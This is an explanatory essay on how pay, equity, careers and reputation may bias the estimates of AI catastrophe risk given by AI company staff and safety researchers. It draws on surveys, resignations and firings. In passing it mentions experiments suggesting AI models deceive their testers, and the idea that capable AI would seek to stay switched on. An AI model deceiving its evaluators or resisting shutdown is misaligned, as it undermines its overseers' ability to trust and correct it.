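# Incentives to understate AI risk among the people who build AI

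## How estimates of AI catastrophe can be biased by who gives them

A catastrophe estimate, usually called p(doom) in conversation, is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Many people who give these estimates work for companies that build AI, and their pay, careers and reputations may lead them to give lower numbers. Many others went into AI safety research because they were already worried about the danger, which raises the average. Anyone using these estimates has to judge which effect is stronger among the people who answered.

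Estimates of the odds of AI catastrophe reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

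### What people are estimating, and who they are

Researchers who ask for a catastrophe estimate often borrow their wording from Katja Grace, who has led four large surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts since 2016. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

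Other people's estimates carry the same label but answer different questions. Hubinger's figure was for extinction alone, within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, so a loss of control that killed no one would not count. One respondent to a February 2026 poll, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published figures from under 0.01%, for the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and cautions that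 definitions of doom vary. None of these figures is a measured frequency. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

The people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe belong to overlapping groups. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. An industry researcher is a researcher employed by any company that builds or sells AI, frontier developer or not. A safety researcher works mainly on reducing harm from advanced AI, inside or outside a company. Other estimates come from academics in the rest of the field and from forecasters, including "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-range questions. Hubinger is a safety researcher at a frontier developer, so the biases of both groups may affect his estimates.

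Outsiders know least about the views of the rest of the frontier developers' staff. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, went to authors at six academic venues where these companies publish less and less, so their researchers are probably under-represented. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of three frontier developers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Palisade had approached people through its own contacts and that a disproportionate share came from safety teams. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the 2023 AI Impacts survey left out the main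 conferences on AI and ethics.

A pooled estimate is one number, such as a median or a mean, made from many people's estimates of catastrophe. People pool estimates because no single one deserves much trust, but someone still has to make decisions. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. Pooled estimates also help people judge how large a problem AI is compared with others. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes from AI and from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from universities,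 industry, government and civil society to set priorities among the risks of AI itself.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (2026), Hanania notes that the middle half of answers in the December 2024 survey ranged from 1% to 25%, and asks what a non-expert should do with that. One reader replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy. That seems right about whether to act at all, but it helps less when a funder has to divide a budget between AI and pandemics. A bias that moved everyone's estimate from 17% to 2% would lead that funder to spend too little on AI.

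### Four places where bias can enter

Suppose a pollster asks the engineers at a hypothetical frontier AI developer how likely an AI catastrophe is, and their median answer is 2%. That figure could be biased by who joined the field, who stayed in it, what they came to believe, or what they told the pollster.

Estimates of catastrophe at an AI company can be biased by who chooses to work there. For example, Ana and Ben both finish doctorates in machine learning. Ana thinks the risk is 20% and turns down a job at the company, while Ben thinks it is 2% and accepts. If everyone who joins shares Ben's view, the company's median estimate is 2%, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. A milder selection effect may affect AI research as a whole, since few people devote a career to a technology they expect to disappoint. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*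 (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But researchers can expect AI to become very capable without expecting it to be safe, and those who expect very powerful systems soon might well give higher catastrophe estimates for that reason.

Estimates can also be biased by who leaves. If the company hires ten engineers, five who put the risk at 2% and five who put it at 20%, and four of the more worried ones quit, the median estimate among the remaining six falls to 2%. But some worried people stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and told Palisade that only the belief that the work directly reduces the risk keeps someone like Nanda there. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because, in Ladish's view, AI development needs real government oversight. These cases, both reported by SMARTmania,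 suggest that worry alone does not decide who leaves.

Suppose Carla joins an AI company believing that the chance of AI catastrophe is 20%. She hunts for flaws in the method whenever an experiment suggests that AI models deceive their testers, but reads only the abstract when one suggests that they behave well. After five years there, she sincerely believes the chance is 2%. Psychologists call this habit motivated skepticism, which means holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence, usually without noticing.

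People who build AI may understate its risk, meaning they state a lower risk than they believe. For example, a developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% might answer 2% because the survey came to a work address and a promotion is due. If an equally worried colleague doesn't answer the survey, that also lowers the median.

Counter-selection refers to all the pressures that lower, silence or remove high catastrophe estimates among people who build AI. It is useful to distinguish these pressures because a remedy for one does nothing for the others. For example, a truly anonymous survey might get Dev to answer 20%, but Ben and Carla would still sincerely answer 2%, and the survey would never reach Ana.

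In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which describes an older anonymous survey, one commenter tried to test for understatement. If people understate the risk in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed ones. But three still earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than this one, so anonymity alone was not enough to produce high estimates. The test is weak because the surveys had different respondents and somewhat different questions, and differences in who answered could easily outweigh any effect of anonymity.

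### Upward selection

Upward selection is the tendency of people who already think the risk is high to become safety researchers or to answer surveys about it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million has little reason to make a career of preventing it, while someone who puts it at 30% may feel that no other job is worth doing. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median estimate of 25% from 59 attendees, polled before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, and describes them as self-selected. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, given them memos reflecting the core of those ideas, and then polled them. The reply was that many had probably answered before they read the memos, but this doesn't address how the attendees were chosen. Another reader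 added that people who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) likewise acknowledges that everyone approached for an interview already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

Surveys can suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) on when machines would match human abilities, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails to 28 non-respondents and got three answers, all with earlier dates than the mean of their group. One would expect later dates if only sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to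 settle the question. AI Impacts tries to limit the problem by writing to every author it can reach and not mentioning risk in the invitation. Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to reply. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same 5% median as everyone else. About 85% of the researchers contacted never answered, so some doubt remains. Still, selection seems to push estimates up strongly in a poll of safety leaders and fairly weakly in a broad survey of published researchers.

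### Why a gap between groups is not proof of bias

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can't be scored for accuracy the way weather forecasts can, because the true probability is unknown and the catastrophe could happen only once. Survey data can therefore show that one group gives lower estimates than another, but not how far either group is from the truth. Suppose industry researchers estimate 5% and safety researchers estimate 25%. If the true probability is 25%, the industry researchers' estimate is far too low. If it is 1%, both estimates are too high, and the industry researchers are closer despite their incentive to understate the risk.

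A gap like this can arise without any pressure on anyone if people choose jobs that fit the views they already hold. Suppose that twenty of a hundred graduates put the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% and the other eighty put it at 5%, for a mean of 10%. The twenty go into safety research and the eighty build products. A poll ten years later finds 30% in one group and 5% in the other, although nobody has changed their estimate. The poll does not show whether 10% was a good estimate.

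A gap in estimates may also reflect differences in knowledge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that only 21% of surveyed AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very capable AI systems with different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but their low estimates might instead explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find the first argument weak may not go on to learn the vocabulary.

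Knowledge of the subject can also lower estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares caution that two people are not a trend, but they offer the plausible explanation that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments raised on stage. They also expect AI researchers in general to be influenced in both directions. Understanding the technical difficulties could raise their estimates, while career selection and a feeling that the problem is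 tractable could lower them.

Percentage points are a poor measure of the gap between two estimates. A five-point difference is slight between 50% and 55% but enormous between 0.1% and 5.1%, and subtracting ten points from an estimate of 5% gives a negative probability. Statisticians avoid these problems by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the natural logarithm of 1/19 is about −2.94. Halving the odds subtracts about 0.69 from the log-odds, whatever the original estimate. Shifting or averaging log-odds never produces a probability below 0 or above 1, but answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds.

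Comparing experts who have similar training but work for different kinds of organisation comes closest to isolating the employer's effect. A difference in their risk judgments is an affiliation effect. Similar training makes knowledge a less likely explanation, but the comparison does not distinguish Ben's case from Carla's or Dev's. A company may have changed its researchers' minds, taught them discretion, or hired people who already thought the risk was low. Telling these apart requires examining the pressures themselves, beginning with what a worried employee stands to lose.

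## Pay, shares and exit terms

An engineer at a frontier developer may own shares worth many years of salary, and it is natural to suspect that this affects what the engineer says about the risk of catastrophe. The suspicion rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A researcher's wealth depends on the value of the company.
2. The company's value falls if people widely believe that the risk is high and act on that belief.
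3. The researcher's own statements affect how widely people believe it.
4. So the researcher gains by stating a low risk.

The first premise is true of most people at frontier developers. The second has some support. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious safety incident could provoke a backlash that hurts the business. The third premise is false for nearly everyone at frontier developers, at least if the effect has to come through the share price.

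### What employees own

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares. Some awards are options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, and others are restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee meets certain conditions. Awards vest, meaning they become the employee's own, mainly through time worked at the company, and anyone who leaves forfeits whatever has not yet vested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's restricted stock units take four years of service to vest.

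OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) cites the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which spent £258 million on about 110 people, mostly on salaries and share awards.

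Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that the company's outstanding options and stock units come to nearly $44 million per employee at that price. Most employees probably own much less, because early recruits have the cheapest options and the staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives two outside estimates. The research firm Sacra thinks that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested shares before tax, which would leave at least 2,500 current employees below that amount. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, thinks that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each.

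Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to sell some shares before any public listing. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in August 2026. By then investors valued the company at $852 billion, up from $500 billion at the October sale, according to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie*. Anthropic's shareholders, including staff, sold about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An employee who kept 100,000 shares from April until the November listing gained about $5.7 million on paper.

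Selling shares makes an employee's wealth depend less on the company's success. Someone who has made $30 million from selling shares can live comfortably whatever happens to OpenAI. Anthropic's staff had less chance to sell at the listing, because they could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the annual results.

Some shareholders also plan to give shares away. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged 80% of their stake to philanthropy, although IBTimes UK notes that they can revoke the pledges. The founders' pledges, employees' pledges and a new company fund are together meant to direct about a fifth of Anthropic's stock to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). The pledges reduce what the donors stand to gain personally, but a founder who hopes to fund malaria treatment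 with Anthropic shares still has a reason to want a high share price.

### How far one person's words can move the share price

Suppose Elena joins a frontier developer worth $1.5 trillion, and her contract gives her $4 million in shares. If she publishes a warning that lowers the company's value by $1.5 billion, or 0.1%, her shares lose $4,000. Most employees' warnings, even repeated ones, would not move the price.

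Executives can have much more to lose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The same 0.1% fall would cost him about $30 million, and investors pay attention to what he says. The financial argument therefore applies best to the public statements of a few leaders with large holdings. Even for them, financial interest doesn't determine what they will say, since Dario Amodei had a large stake in Anthropic when he gave his 25% estimate.

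Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is about the best test we have of whether an ordinary researcher can affect a company's value. His post announcing it had over 115 million views within two days, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not go public in 2026 and gave concerns about AI safety as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* connects the two events but leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned.

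OpenAI's listing showed signs of delay before Coxon resigned. The company had set no date when it filed confidentially in June, and Walter reports that observers took the August buyback as a sign that the listing was not imminent. The companies' values also did not collapse after the resignation. In November a private funding round reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*), and Anthropic sold its shares for more than its initial target range. Both companies might have been worth more without Coxon's post. But if such a famous warning had no obvious effect on prices, other researchers have little reason to worry that their own warnings would lower the value of their shares.

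An anonymous survey answer matters even less. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had 1,580 respondents, so if Elena changed her answer from 20% to 2%, the median would move by at most one place in a ranked list of 1,580 answers. No investor would notice. If money lowers her answer, it must do so another way. Her employer might be able to punish her for speaking, or she might have come to believe the risk is low because that belief is comfortable.

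### The price of resigning, warning or answering a survey

Suppose Elena's $4 million in shares vests evenly over four years, and the share price stays the same. After one year she owns $1 million in shares, and the other $3 million hasn't vested. The table shows how much of this award she would lose by taking different actions after one year or after four.

| What Elena does | Loss after one year | Loss after four years |
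|---|---|---|
| Resigns | $3 million | Nothing |
| Stays and warns under her own name | $3 million × the chance of dismissal | Nothing |
| Answers an anonymous survey | About zero | About zero |
| Leaves and refuses to promise silence, where the company can cancel vested shares | Up to $4 million | Up to $4 million |

If Elena thinks a public warning carries a 10% chance of dismissal, its expected cost after one year is $300,000. An anonymous answer costs her something only if she doubts its anonymity. If she sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that her employer will trace the answer and dismiss her, the expected cost is $3,000. That might make some people skip the question, but it seems a poor explanation for a large gap between two groups' anonymous estimates.

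She would lose at most the $3 million by resigning, and a new employer might make up the loss. Meta offered some researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and its recruitment drive drew more than 20 people from OpenAI. A worried engineer can therefore move from one frontier developer to another and lose little money, or even gain some, but would give up most of it by moving to a charity or a university. This tends to keep people in the industry even when they lose faith in a particular company.

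Real awards vest less smoothly than Elena's. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Someone on that schedule who resigned after eleven months would leave with none of the options. Rising share prices also make leaving costlier. If Elena's shares tripled in value during her first year, she would forfeit $9 million by resigning.

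### OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo

Under an ordinary vesting schedule, employees become freer to speak over time. After four years, Elena owns all the shares she was promised and can resign and criticise the company without losing any. But OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that the promise existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

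Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement promise. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The company then removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had already signed one, except where the promise bound both sides. Kokotajlo did not know that OpenAI would back down when he risked the money.

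A former employee who had signed a promise not to disparage OpenAI could presumably still have told a pollster that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, without mentioning the company. But a cautious person with $2 million at stake might have avoided saying so in case it counted as disparagement. The agreements are therefore good evidence that money kept some former employees from criticising OpenAI in public before May 2024, but much weaker evidence that anyone gave a false answer to an anonymous survey.

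### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon told Mills, "I left before any of my equity vested". He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees there have to stay for six months before any shares vest. News reports are less precise about what he gave up. According to Mills's headline, he gave up his equity. Alexander says that he was likely giving up millions of dollars, and The Standard says that he resigned before his shares had "fully vested", which might suggest that some of them had.

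So Coxon lost no Anthropic shares he already owned. He gave up an award that would have started to vest two months later. Its size is not public, so Alexander's "millions" is a guess, though a plausible one. If his award had been like Elena's, with the first six months' worth vesting together, waiting two more months would have brought him an eighth of it, or $500,000. He would have had to stay four years to get the rest.

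Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. At Stanford University in November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether these shares undermined his credibility. According to NDTV, Coxon agreed they were "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later, The Standard reported, he pledged to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. He has not disclosed how many he has, so the pledge could be worth much more or much less than the Anthropic award he gave up.

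It's hard to see why Coxon's shares should make anyone doubt his warning, though Reich's question makes sense if the issue is whether Coxon lives by his principles. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic while he owned part of OpenAI. If warnings lower the value of AI companies, he was speaking against his own financial interest. The shares would be a reason to doubt the warning only if alarm raises OpenAI's value, or if he expected the warning to hurt Anthropic and help OpenAI.

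### Why someone who expects a catastrophe might still build AI

People who really believe AI is dangerous may still have reason to keep building it, though Coxon's critics and supporters both tend to assume they would leave. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains that a developer gets all of their own salary and shares, while most of the harm from human extinction would fall on other people. Grace imagines someone who is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage this person's career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but perhaps not enough to accept a certain loss to remove a 1% risk.

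Suppose a developer estimates that their project has a 1% chance of destroying humanity's future, and calling it off would destroy a tenth of the value of their career. Stopping is worthwhile only if they value humanity's future at more than ten times their whole career, because 1% of ten careers is a tenth of a career. If their estimate of the danger stays the same but there's a 90% chance that a competitor would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping removes only a tenth of the risk. The developer would then have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers.

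Most employees have even less influence than the person in Grace's example. If Elena thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, resigning might reduce it to 19.9999%, and she would give up $3 million that she thinks she has an 80% chance of living to spend. Someone who counted every stranger's life equally might still resign, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average. Few people make decisions that way, and those who do may conclude that they can save more lives by staying.

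Coxon described something like this in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon isn't sure he was right to leave. He said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

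Working at a frontier developer is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Two engineers could hold the same shares and do the same work while one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 30%. The job is still some evidence, because some worried people, like Ana, turn such jobs down.

### Pay at organisations that warn about AI

People who warn about AI for a living also have a financial interest in what others believe. The best-known case is Nate Soares's charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics put Soares's pay at about $235,000 a year and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's at about $600,000. MIRI's defenders have argued about what these sums show but have not disputed them.

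Both salaries are high by the standards of most charities but low by those of frontier developers. Yudkowsky's is less than half of what the average OpenAI employee received in shares alone in 2025. OpenAI advertised $555,000 a year plus equity for a "Head of Preparedness", whose job is also to address AI risk. As a charity, MIRI has no shares to give its staff, so they cannot make fortunes from equity if public fear of AI grows.

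The premise fails for Elena because one engineer's opinion has almost no effect on the value of OpenAI, but it holds rather well for Soares because MIRI depends on donors who care a great deal about what its leaders think. If Soares announced that the risk was only 1%, many of those donors might leave. MIRI kept its funding when Yudkowsky decided in 2001 that making AI safe might be a serious problem, and again in the early 2020s when he concluded that technical work would not solve it in time. But both changes of direction were towards greater alarm, so they don't show that donors would accept a change towards less alarm.

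The pressure on MIRI's leaders also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Soares, a former software engineer at Google and Microsoft, could probably earn more by returning to the industry. It is harder to estimate what Yudkowsky could earn, but a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Both therefore have some financial reason to keep warning about AI, though less than their salaries alone would suggest.

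The finances of AI companies and the organisations that warn about AI are also becoming harder to separate. If Coxon keeps his pledge, some of those organisations will receive more money the higher OpenAI's share price goes.

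## Career and reputational costs of raising the alarm

If an AI researcher published a warning about the technology, her company's share price would hardly move, but her manager would probably read it. People at the company decide whether she gets a promotion, a research budget or permission to publish, and future employers can look up what she said. Companies may also reward confident people over cautious ones. Worried employees may leave, and those who stay may give lower estimates of the risk or keep quiet to avoid sounding like cranks.

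### Praise, promotion and permission to publish

Some current and former AI company employees complained to Palisade Research that AI laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This could happen even if nobody at the company dislikes caution. Suppose Elena and Dev want the same promotion. Elena made a model better at writing code, and can point to a launch, test scores and revenue. Dev persuaded a team to delay a model that might have done harm. Even if the delay prevented harm, Dev can't prove it, so a fair-minded committee might consistently promote people like Elena.

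But companies can reward people for building models without rewarding them for believing the models are safe. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, when a model acquires most of its knowledge, and was very worried anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If companies mainly promoted people who weren't worried, we would expect the opposite. Marks was giving a personal impression, though, and Anthropic may be unusual because its founders and early recruits cared a lot about safety.

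David Robinson thinks OpenAI's problem is its culture. He worked there for about three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that humility doesn't come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. If so, OpenAI could end up with optimistic leaders even if it never punished pessimists. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

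Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru objected and soon lost her job, although Google called her departure a resignation. The month she left, Reuters reported that a Google manager had told researchers to strike a positive tone in a paper on recommendation systems. Neither paper was about human extinction, so these cases are better evidence that companies can control what researchers publish than that this control affects researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk.

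Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how ready the world was for very capable AI, left in October 2024, partly because the company's reviews made it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its safety systems from the inside in 2026, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A redaction may protect a legitimate secret, such as a model's design, rather than hide bad news.

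When reviewers hold back bad news, they may lower outsiders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe more than insiders'. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests, publishes the 15 that its model passed and keeps the five failures to itself. Its staff know the model failed a quarter of the tests, while an academic who reads every published result sees no failures. The academic might give a lower estimate than the staff, despite having no financial interest in the company.

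### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all posted about AI risk in the preceding weeks. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, and Korbak had been unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so.

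OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. The company had been investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model, and suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, while Wang says the reason given was repeatedly opening an executive's email. In NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, Balesni blames the dismissals on "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". The company replied that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

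OpenAI probably fired the three safety researchers for reasons other than their public estimates of the risk, since other employees also expressed alarm that September and the company did not fire them along with these three. The dispute is mostly about how the three handled information and dealt with outsiders, as it was when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was harmless brainstorming, shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

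Colleagues who can't tell whether Balesni lost the job over messages to Greenblatt or over the 10% estimate may still decide it's safer to avoid both. Korbak said that people at OpenAI had told the three fired researchers they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter, which included an open culture of discussion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He argues that OpenAI has to show over time that speaking up doesn't harm people's careers.

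### How departures lower an average

Suppose ten researchers at a company estimate the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The three most worried then resign.

| Whose estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All ten researchers | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The seven who stay | 5% | 5% |
| The three who leave | 30% | 30% |
| The seven who stay, after each doubles their estimate | 10% | 10% |

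The resignations cut the company's mean estimate from 12.5% to 5%. Departures can even hide growing alarm. If a frightening experiment then leads all seven remaining researchers to double their estimates, the mean is 10%, still below the original 12.5%. The median, at 10%, does show the increase in this case.

OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned that May and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, told the magazine that the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. But Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who left that August, both went to Anthropic. Moves like these can lower the average estimate of AI risk among OpenAI's staff and raise it among Anthropic's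 without changing the industry average.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left the industry when he quit Google in May 2023. He said he had done so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He had evidently felt some duty to watch his words, even without a threat from his employer. Because he left, a pollster comparing industry researchers with everyone else would now count his current estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction in the second group.

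A list of resignations can exaggerate the effect, because people also leave for other reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). People who aren't worried also leave, to start companies or join rivals, and their departures attract less attention. If the three least worried of the ten researchers had resigned instead, the mean would have risen to about 17%.

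At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, hiring probably changes employees' average estimate of AI risk more than departures do. Suppose the original 940 employees had a mean estimate of 20% and the roughly 4,400 newcomers a mean of 5%. The company's mean would fall to about 7.7%. If 50 people who put the risk at 40% then resigned, it would fall only to about 7.4%.

### Sounding sober

Suppose two experts testify in favour of the same AI safety law. One says the chance of catastrophe is 2%, which is small but too large to ignore. The other says 60%. Many listeners will take the first for a careful scientist and the second for a crank before either has given a reason. An expert who believes 60% and wants the law to pass may therefore say 10%, and might even consider this responsible if a higher number could cause panic. Once most public estimates are low, anyone who gives a high one looks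 even stranger.

For years, talk of human extinction from AI fell outside what Fortune (2026) calls "career-safe" political speech. Someone embarrassed by their high estimate of the risk can state a lower one or decline to give one, and declining may distort a pooled estimate more. In the earlier example of ten researchers, before anyone resigns, if the three most worried halve their estimates, the mean falls from 12.5% to 8% and the median stays at 7.5%. If those three decline to answer, both fall to 5%. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of development terrifying. His answer may well have been honest, but it contained no number that a pollster could include in an average.

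The most direct testimony about softened statements comes from Coxon, who wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. Colleagues soon backed him in public. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts. In one, Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers. In another, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

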